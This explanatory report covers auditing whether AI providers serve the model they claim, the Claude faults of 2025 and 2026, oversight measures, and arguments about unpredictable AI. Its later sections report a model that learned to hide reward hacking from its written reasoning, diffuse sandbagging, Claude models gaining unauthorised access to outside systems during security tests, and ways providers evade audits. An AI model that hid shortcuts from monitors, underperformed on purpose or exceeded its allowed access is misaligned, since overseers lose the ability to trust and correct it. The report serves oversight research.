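At temperature zero there is no noise to recreate, so anyone with the weights can run the test without a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. The answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more.

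Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score is evidence that the provider ran something other than the auditor's specification, but it doesn't show that the answers are worse. A dishonest provider could also pass this test by running the full model only when a request sets the temperature to zero.

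### Auditing without a shared seed

Some methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its choice of tokens. In Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider multiplies a token's activations by a random matrix to compress them into a short list of numbers, called a fingerprint. The auditor recomputes the fingerprint and measures its distance from the provider's. Multiplying by a random matrix in this way roughly preserves distances, so a few numbers can stand in for thousands.

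Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. Internal numbers are more informative than tokens because they change even when the chosen token stays the same. However, the fingerprints show only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could produce an answer by other means, run the correct model over it and return valid fingerprints. This would save little computation, but it could hide tampering.

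Customers who receive only text can use statistical tests. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 security studies, reports that one early test, which compares samples from two sources, had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a difference with about ten answers per prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) set a harder task: the provider substitutes another model for only 10% of requests, and the test must not flag legitimate differences in temperature, penalties and system prompts. With 200 requests, adapted versions of the early test and a similar one never detected the substitution.

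*API-TAIL* scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch and counts the answers that still look odd. An honest provider's settings tend to shift every answer, whereas a substitute model produces a few strange ones. The method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons, and no honest service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. But it never detected 10% substitution in one comparison, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. The method is also designed to treat changes of number format as honest, so a customer who pays for 16-bit weights would need a different test to check for them.

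How well an auditor can detect quantization from text alone depends on the prompt. If a provider substitutes a cheaper version for a share ε of requests, and the auditor detects each substituted answer with probability q, the auditor needs about 3/(εq) answers for a 95% chance of detecting at least one. The same calculation applies to rare failures in testing. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), q was 0.42 for a 4-bit version of a small model on a prompt with many possible answers, so an auditor would need about 72 requests to detect 10% substitution. On a more predictable prompt, q was only 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of 0.05, and the test failed.

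If the weights are secret, customers can compare a reseller with the developer's own service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions near the limits of what a model knows, and it detected all 155 substitutions with no false alarms in 16 controls. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often each service gives particular one-word answers. Its threat model includes a provider that recognises published audit prompts and sends only those to the real model, so auditors need to keep writing new ones. Neither method can check the developer, because the developer's own service is the reference.

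Cryptographic proofs could fill that gap. *IMMACULATE* (2026) requires the provider to prove how far its logits were from those of the full-precision model, so the two don't have to match bit for bit. In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the provider keeps its weights private but publishes a binding commitment to them and to its number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It then proves that randomly chosen parts of a computation fit the commitment.

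Song reports that one proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds on a GPU, although checking such a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
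|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full prompt, sampling method and seed | Other models, quantization, sampling faults | Changes smaller than the differences between honest machines |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, full prompt and fingerprints from the provider | Other models and quantization, within a few tokens | Faulty or dishonest sampling |
| *API-TAIL* | Weights and a few hundred answers | Another model on some of the requests | Changes of number format, closely related models |
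| *KBF* and *One Token Is Enough* | A trusted service running the same model | Resellers that substitute another model | Faults in the trusted service |
| *FlashProve-Next* | A public commitment and a proof for each answer | Large departures from the committed set-up, even with secret weights | Departures below the chosen limit |

None of the cryptographic or hardware defences that Zhou and colleagues reviewed can be adopted by customers without the provider's cooperation.

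### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

The three faults that degraded Claude in 2025 show what an audit would have to catch. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives the details:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
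- From about the same date, a compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they disagreed about which token ranked highest. For certain batch sizes, a fast approximate method of finding the top tokens returned completely wrong results.

The compiler fault was a case of sensitivity to execution conditions. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, depending on factors such as which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. The other two faults were ordinary mistakes in the execution conditions. Sampling randomness made all three harder to recognize, because a wrong token looks like an unlucky draw. The opacity of the weights mattered little, since the engineers fixed the faults without having to explain how Claude works.

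Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The routing error began on 5 August, but Anthropic did not open an incident until early September.

Token-DiFR would probably have detected the compiler fault. Karvonen and colleagues simulated something similar by making 1% of tokens a random choice between the two most probable. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score could not distinguish this fault from the variation expected from an honest provider. When they used only the most extreme scores, about one in 10,000, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The auditor's own software would have to be free of the fault, which is a reason to use a slower but exact method on a different type of chip. Activation fingerprints would have missed the compiler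 fault, because the model's internal numbers were correct and the error occurred later, when the token was chosen.

The routing error would have been harder to find because it affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A random sample of 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of including no affected requests, and the auditor would have needed about 370 for a 95% chance of including at least one. The auditor would also have needed to score each answer separately, because averaging one bad answer with a hundred good ones would hide it. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests, according to InfoQ. A sample of 20 from that hour would very likely have included an affected request.

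Only Anthropic could have run such an audit, because Claude's weights are secret. Outsiders might have compared Anthropic's own service with Claude on Amazon's and Google's platforms, which the TPU misconfiguration and the compiler fault did not affect. But tests that cannot reliably detect 10% substitution would have been unlikely to detect a fault in under 1% of answers.

### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

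In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had gotten worse, but this time the model was running correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to the software around the model, mainly Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make answers faster. On 26 March, it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

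In all three cases, users typed the same requests as before, but the model received different text or a different setting. The word limit also illustrates sensitivity, since one added instruction measurably reduced code quality. As in 2025, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Token-DiFR would have flagged the service or passed it depending on which prompt the auditor replayed. Almost every token matches, and the service passes, when the auditor uses the exact text and settings that the model received. The answers diverge if the auditor instead rebuilds the prompt from what the user typed and the previous system prompt, as they did for the Llama providers with an old template. The easiest way to detect the deleted reasoning would be to compare successive requests in one session and check whether earlier text had disappeared.

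Reading the code could also reveal that bug. Human and automated reviewers had missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so Anthropic took more than a week to identify the cause. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when the company later gave it the faulty changes and the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### What a provider has to log

An auditor can check an old answer only if the provider recorded enough at the time.

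| What to log | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| A hash of the weights, and the number formats of the weights and cache | To confirm that the trusted copy is the same model |
| Every token the model received, including system prompts, retrieved text and earlier reasoning | To recompute the logits, and to compare this text with what the user typed |
| Every token the model generated, including hidden reasoning | One missing token changes the logits at every later position |
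| The sampling method, temperature, cutoffs and seed | To recreate the noise |
| If a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, the identity of the small model and whether the large one accepted or replaced each token | The sampling rule differs between accepted and replaced tokens |
| The server, chip type, number of chips, software version and time | To choose comparable honest runs and trace a fault to particular machines |
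| The reasoning effort and the version of the application | To find changes like those in Claude Code |

Unlike an exact replay, this audit doesn't require knowing which other requests were in the batch, because the threshold already allows for the rounding differences they cause.

The provider writes this log, so the auditor needs some assurance that it is genuine. The provider could send the customer a hash of each log entry along with the answer, which would prevent it from rewriting the entry later. The auditor should then choose at random which entries to check. The customer should choose the seed, or a fixed rule should set it in advance. Otherwise, the provider could try many seeds and return the answer it preferred, and that answer would still pass the test.

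Full logs contain users' private conversations, so there is good reason for the privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. A provider could limit this exposure by keeping full entries only for a random sample of requests, or for test requests that look like ordinary traffic. A small sample would still reveal a fault that affects most answers, but it might miss a rarer one like the early routing error.

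### Whether the model is safe

A successful audit is strong evidence of which computation produced an answer, or proof within stated limits if the method is cryptographic, but it does not show that the computation was good. The refund model with a hidden trigger phrase would pass Token-DiFR even on requests where the phrase made it approve a fraudulent refund, because the auditor's trusted copy would approve the refund too.

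An audit can establish whether customers are getting the same model and settings that safety testers used, and therefore whether the test results, good or bad, apply to the service. A failed audit does not show that the service is dangerous. A 4-bit version of a model may refuse harmful requests as reliably as the original, but someone would have to test it to find out.

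## Choosing oversight that fits the source of unpredictability

An operator who has confirmed that the right model is running still has to guard against its mistakes, and the best safeguard depends on why the model makes them. Suppose a support agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day and wrongly approves one in 1,000 purely by chance, or two a day. If a person reviews every approval and catches 90% of the wrong ones, about one gets through every five days. If refunds are also limited to $100 each, the average loss is at most $20 a day.

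Suppose the agent has the hidden rule described earlier and approves any request that contains the phrase "per the March addendum". The company may have measured a very low failure rate, but someone who learns the phrase can send 2,000 such requests in a day and ask for $200,000. If ordinary refunds come to about $20,000 a day, the company could stop automatic approvals once the day's total reached $30,000. This cap would limit the loss from any cause, including causes nobody had thought of.

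### Matching measures to sources

Redundancy, review and limits on volume suit failures that occur at a known, steady rate. Varied inputs and safety margins suit sensitivity. For opacity, the operator needs monitoring, interpretability and limits on what the system may do.

| Measure | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking several times and taking a vote | Errors that differ from draw to draw | Errors the model makes every time |
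| Human review of a random sample | Failures common enough to turn up in the sample | Rare failures, and ones the reviewer can't recognise |
| Limiting the number of uses | A known rate that stays the same | An attacker or a new kind of input that raises the rate |
| Trying several wordings and acting only if the answers agree | Decisions that a small change would tip | A trigger that every wording contains |
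| Sending close calls to a person | Decisions near a boundary | Confident mistakes |
| Monitoring actions and written reasoning | Unexplained behaviour that leaves visible signs | Behaviour that leaves none |
| Interpretability | New cases that the explanation covers | Random draws, for which it can give only the odds |
| Restricting permissions | Harm from any source, within the restricted area | Wrong answers that need no special permission |

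Sending close calls to a person creates a safety margin. Suppose the agent approves a refund when the model gives approval a probability above 0.5, and otherwise refuses it. As explained earlier, a rounding difference can move a probability of 0.5 by about 3 percentage points, which is enough to turn a refusal into an approval. The company could instead approve above 0.9, refuse below 0.1 and send everything in between to a person. Near 0.9, the same disturbance moves the probability by only about 1 percentage point. It may change whether a person sees the case, but it can't turn an approval into a refusal. Rewording a request may move the probability much further, so the company has to measure that effect before choosing the thresholds.

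This margin does not protect against the hidden phrase if the model gives approval a probability of 0.99 whenever the phrase appears. Trying several wordings also fails if they all keep the phrase. If one wording drops it, the answers will differ, which gives the company a reason to investigate.

### Voting against independent and shared errors

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time. The operator asks each question n times with fresh seeds and takes the majority answer. If every answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong only when at least three are:

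10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

When errors are random, voting among five answers cuts the error rate from 10% to under 1%. A model that always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong also has a 10% error rate, but voting doesn't help because all five answers to those questions are wrong. The table also includes a mixed case, in which the model always fails on 5% of questions and fails at random on the others often enough to bring the total to 10%.

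| Answers per question | All errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the mixed case, almost all the benefit comes from the first few votes, and no number of votes brings the error below 5%. Voting can also increase the error. If the model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of five answers is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 is wrong 75% of the time.

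Shared errors are also harder to notice, because unanimous answers look reliable. A consistency score for agents doesn't reveal them either, since an agent that makes the same mistake on every attempt gets a perfect score. An operator can estimate how many errors are shared by asking questions with known answers twice each and counting how often both answers are wrong. This will happen on 1% of questions if the errors are independent, 5.3% in the mixed case and 10% if all the errors are shared.

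When one model answers the same question five times and the most common answer is chosen, fixing the seed makes the vote useless because the five answers would normally be identical. Asking five different models helps only if they make different mistakes.

### How much of a model's error repeats

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the errors of language models repeat. They divide the error on each question into two parts:

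error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error (bias plus variance, summed over all the questions) that is due to variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and higher if its mistakes vary.

The main results use a version of this formula based on the divergence between probability distributions, but a simpler version based on the Brier score gave similar results. For the Brier score, an answer is a list with a 1 for the option the model picked and a 0 for every other option, and the error is the squared distance from the correct list. If the model picks the right option with probability q and otherwise always picks the same wrong one, bias² is 2(1 − q)² and variance is 2q(1 − q), so the incoherence on that question is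 q.

| Model's answers to one question | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed software bugs in SWE-bench, and answered questions about AI risk, such as being disconnected. The researchers generally drew at least 30 answers to each question, using different seeds.

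On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 answers came from ten sets of worked examples placed before the question, with three draws per set. The variance on these tests therefore combines sampling randomness with sensitivity to the prompt. An operator needs to separate the two, because a vote among answers to one prompt averages out only the sampling randomness. The nested calculation described earlier could separate them, since three draws per set are enough to estimate the variation from the seed alone.

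Models that reasoned for longer or took more actions made less consistent errors. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate. Question difficulty therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the result doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency. A model whose reasoning goes wrong may both write more and give an odd answer.

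Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An operator who cut reasoning short to make a model more consistent might therefore make it less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. Errors on the hardest questions stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

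They also tested a form of voting by averaging the probabilities from up to 32 answers by o4-mini to each GPQA question. As the theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. They warn that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because its actions often can't be undone. The agent would have to vote on a proposed action before carrying it out. For example, a company could sample five decisions about a refund before paying it, but a vote held after the agent had deleted a customer's database would come too late.

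### Whether future failures will resemble industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like an industrial accident by misbehaving unpredictably, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, redundancy and error correction would deserve more attention, and hidden goals somewhat less. Their measurements support the prediction about accidents better than the prediction about wrong goals.

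Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while consistent errors also become more common. Suppose a model's total error on easy tasks is 20 points, half from bias and half from variance. On harder tasks it is 40 points, 15 from bias and 25 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 62.5%, but bias has also grown by half, from 10 points to 15.

The measure also counts rare behaviour as inconsistent, even if deliberate. A model that sabotages a task in the same way in 1% of runs, and completes it correctly in the rest, corresponds to the last row of the table above, with an incoherence of 99%. A rare failure can still be almost certain to happen at least once in a large deployment.

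Varied behaviour doesn't rule out a single goal either. On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues record which of a task's automated tests the model's code passes. Suppose a task has ten tests and a saboteur breaks a random one each time. Each test passes 90% of the time, so the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09 and the incoherence is 90%. If the saboteur always broke the same test, the incoherence would be 0%. An honest but careless programmer could produce either pattern.

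Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models considers the threat of diffuse sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks. If the shortfalls took different forms, each would look like an ordinary mistake and count largely as variance. A vote might remove many of the errors without revealing that they had a common purpose.

Bias is also defined only relative to a chosen target. A science question has an answer key, but there is none for the goals a model may have picked up in training. For open-ended questions about AI risk, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied. They acknowledge that their tasks probably had no serious mismatch between what developers rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve, because training reduces the other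 errors but not that one. This is a large exception, since a wrongly specified reward is one of the main reasons people expect models to pursue wrong goals.

Real incidents don't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

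The models acted purposefully, so the misconfigured connection and missing safeguards don't fully explain what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three cases, and a similar one in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), partly to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models seem to have pursued the goal they were given too single-mindedly, in a setting that nobody intended. A reliable block on internet access would have prevented the four cases Anthropic assessed, whether or not the models' behaviour was consistent.

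Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but this rate does not measure the risk of putting such a model on the open internet, because the first stage of the search found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Even a web address in the text could count as a sign.

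Hägele and colleagues have good evidence that long tasks produce inconsistent errors, at least in the models they tested, so it makes sense to add checks and ways to undo mistakes as tasks get longer. Their evidence doesn't justify relaxing the search for consistent, hidden misbehaviour.

### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Operators who can't explain a model often watch it instead. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The monitor can stop the agent before it does harm. AISI uses the term "monitorability" for the extent to which monitors can catch a system. AISI's tests of unreleased models suggest that several properties that monitorability depends on are weakening.

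Training can weaken oversight that relies on reading a model's written reasoning. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Developers can discourage this by penalising shortcuts during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's written reasoning in one training run. A model can avoid this kind of penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, so the training encourages both.

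Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in step with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start had become 126 by the end. The model mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, so the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

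In a comparable run, the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. But both runs were small and neither figure comes from a production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

Neither a fixed seed nor exact arithmetic would help here. In the formula y = F(x, e, s), a fixed seed controls s and exact arithmetic controls e, but the penalty changed the weights, which are part of F. The two measures could make the model repeat the same misleading reasoning exactly, with the shortcut still unmentioned.

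Sampling more answers might help if the omissions are independent. If the model has a 36.4% chance of staying silent each time it takes a shortcut, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of five runs that take a shortcut will mention it. If the model is always silent on certain tasks, more runs won't help on those tasks.

The remedy has to address both the training and the monitor. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Monitors can also check the work itself, for instance by running code on tests the model has not seen. Anthropic has this problem too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which outlines the company's August risk report, says it exposes written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

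A model may also be able to control its reasoning without any such accident. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any other model available in October 2026, including newer ones. CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, did not exist when the model was released, so nobody knew this at the time, including operators who relied on its reasoning.

### What METR doubted in Anthropic's risk report

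In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The reviewers gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

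These doubts are mostly about opacity. Anthropic's case depends on claims about what the models would do in situations nobody has observed. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report's list of limitations includes the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find than expected. The second possibility is a more serious version of the hidden refund phrase. Running the same tests with a thousand seeds, or on batch-invariant kernels, would not resolve either possibility.

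The argument from limited capability is reassuring because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A system that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whether its behaviour is random, sensitive or opaque. But the argument has to be made again for every new model, and it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic warns that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Once a model is capable enough to carry out such a plan, the case for safety has to rest on alignment training and safeguards, which METR found less convincing.

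Anthropic monitors its internal use of models by scanning transcripts afterwards, and it blocks some actions with sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), code reviews and automated classifiers. These measures suit an opaque system, but examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but they could not independently check how well the monitors worked.

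A reviewer with more access could test that by adding known misbehaviour to a set of transcripts and counting how much the monitors flag. If they catch 95 of 100 planted cases, they probably catch most misbehaviour of the same kind. The result is weak evidence about kinds the reviewer did not think to plant, so strict limits on the model's permissions would still be worth keeping.

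## Checking arguments that AI is dangerous because it is unpredictable

Many arguments about AI risk depend on the word "unpredictable", and some change its meaning partway through. *FlyAI* (2024), a paper about feeding a living fly's responses into an AI's decisions, does this within a page. It defines unpredictability as people's inability to foresee what an intelligent system will do to reach its goals. It then calls a less predictable system safer, after mentioning hackers who worked out how some AI systems behaved by finding the seeds of their random number generators.

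Hiding the random seed protects a system from hackers who need to predict its sampling. It doesn't follow that anyone is safer when the system's own operator can't foresee what it will do.

### A procedure

A reader can catch this kind of slip in three steps.

1. Ask who is predicting what. Note whether the predictor has the weights and a computer to run them on, and whether the argument needs an exact action, a rate or only an outcome.
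2. Replace "unpredictable" with the source it stands for, separately in each place where it appears.
3. Read the argument again and see whether each step is still true and the conclusion still follows.

| If "unpredictable" means | The claim becomes | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | The next answer depends on a random draw | Answers still vary in the same way when the seed is fixed |
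| Sensitivity | A small change in wording or conditions alters the result | Controlled small changes leave the result alone |
| Opacity | Nobody understands the system well enough to foresee its behaviour in new cases | People correctly predict unfamiliar cases |
| Greater skill | The system finds actions that its observers would not have thought of | Observers can name its actions without help |

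*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligence, uses several of these meanings and partly separates them. It says that no human could predict a top chess program's moves, which is unpredictability due to skill. It also says that general AI systems are unpredictable because their training is so complex, which is closer to opacity, and that their outputs contain randomness. Fixing the seed would remove only the randomness, so any danger that comes from skill or opacity would remain.

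*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), an opinion article in Scientific American, is mainly about opacity. Arvan argues that however well a language model does in safety tests, it may have learned a harmful interpretation of its goals that appears only later. Because there are always infinitely many such interpretations, Arvan concludes that tests can give at best an illusion of safety.

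A finite set of tests can't establish what a system will do in untested cases, as the refund model with its hidden phrase showed. But the same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator, whose correct answers so far fit infinitely many rules for the sums nobody has tried. Tests can show that a failure is rare under the conditions tested. They are weak evidence about failures that occur only under a new condition, such as the model gaining more power, which is the case Arvan worries about most.

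### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
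4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

In this argument, a person tries to predict every exact decision the AI makes. "Unpredictable" refers to the AI's greater skill, since none of the argument's steps involves random draws, sensitivity to small changes or unexplained weights.

The contradiction arises only if the person predicts all the decisions. The proof therefore shows that the person will fail to predict at least one decision, but not which one or how many. A child who has mastered tic-tac-toe can still predict that a superintelligence will never lose at it. An operator may care most about one decision, such as whether the system stops when told to, and the proof does not establish whether people can predict that one.

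Replaying the computation is a stronger test. Suppose a developer controls the weights, the seed and the execution conditions, and runs a copy of the system on the same input before the original acts. The developer then knows exactly what the original will decide and could make the same decision, so step 2 holds. But copying the answer has not made the developer any smarter, so step 3 fails.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this objection by claiming only that someone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid". The argument is then sound for chess, but it applies only to unaided human minds, and people who oversee AI have computers.

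Replay has practical limits. The developer needs the exact input in advance, which is impossible for an agent that reads live web pages, and the original has to wait while the copy runs. Someone who knows an action may also still not know what it will lead to, and this is a more serious problem for oversight than the one in the proof. A weak chess player who sees the champion's next move may not understand why giving up the queen wins the game. Similarly, a reviewer could read a superhuman agent's whole plan beforehand and approve something harmful.

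*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* gives a version of the argument based on world models. A more intelligent agent has a better model of its environment, and a less intelligent agent would have to reproduce that model to predict the more intelligent one. Replay answers this version too, because the computer holds the better model and the person doesn't have to. The essay's distinction between predicting an agent's actions and predicting its goals is more useful. It treats predicting the actions of a sufficiently intelligent agent as hopeless, and argues that safety then depends on predicting its goals.

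Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make better-than-chance statistical predictions and work towards safer AI, but nevertheless concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That conclusion needs a further premise, that complete safety requires predicting every decision. If a payment system rejects every refund above $100, its owner knows that the agent using it can't pay out $200 in a single refund, whatever the agent decides. The proof does not establish that complete safety is impossible, though it may well be for other reasons, as it is for bridges and aircraft.

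### Foreseeing the result without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that someone who can't guess Garry Kasparov's moves can still meaningfully believe he is a brilliant chess player. Yudkowsky treats this belief as a forecast that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive, even though they can't predict a single turn. The visitor can predict this without knowing where the drive starts, as long as they know that the friend wants to get there, knows the city and can drive.

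As a program becomes more intelligent, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. This is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Deep Blue's programmers could not have predicted its exact moves against Kasparov, but they knew that it would try to win.

Unpredictability that comes from greater skill is separate from the report's three sources. It would remain if a chess engine made no random draws and were unaffected by tiny changes in its arithmetic. It is closest to opacity, because a weak player can't name the engine's move without running it. But Deep Blue's programmers knew how it chose its moves and still couldn't do the search in their heads. A strong player's skill also gives us reason to expect a particular result, which opacity does not.

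Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to separate this kind of uncertainty from randomness. Suppose he writes down, for every chess position, the probability that Kasparov would make each possible move, and a computer then picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Yudkowsky would be exactly as uncertain about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's, but he would expect to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. If the computer made a surprising move, it would probably be a blunder, whereas a surprising move by Kasparov would probably mean that Yudkowsky had missed something.

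People can't judge how dangerous a system is just from how uncertain they are about its next action. They also need to know what the system is trying to do and how good it is at doing it.

The online *Resources for Part II* of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the idea to AI catastrophe. Any detailed story about the future is unlikely to come true, but the outcome can be easier to predict. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. So nobody being able to describe exactly how AI would defeat humanity is a poor reason to conclude that it can't.

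The chess comparison doesn't establish that AI would win. We expect Kasparov to win because the rules of chess define his goal and his record shows his skill. A forecast that AI will defeat humanity needs separate evidence that its goals would conflict with ours and that it would be capable enough to win, because our inability to foresee its moves shows neither.

Knowing a system's goal may also not be enough to make it safe. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable state, and that most have harmful side effects. The friend could reach the airport faster by driving on the pavement. The visitor trusts the friend not to do this because the friend also cares about things nobody mentioned. Whether an AI has learned to care about them depends on what training put into its weights, so the argument is about opacity again.

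### What an AI can predict about the world

The chaos argument is about how well an AI can predict the world and the people in it, rather than how well people can predict the AI, and it is a reason for less alarm.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) begins with a familiar kind of story, in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with nanofactories that can kill everyone. The AI could plan this only by predicting every link in the chain, and some links would involve chaotic systems. Errors in such systems grow exponentially, so even very precise measurements soon become useless for prediction.

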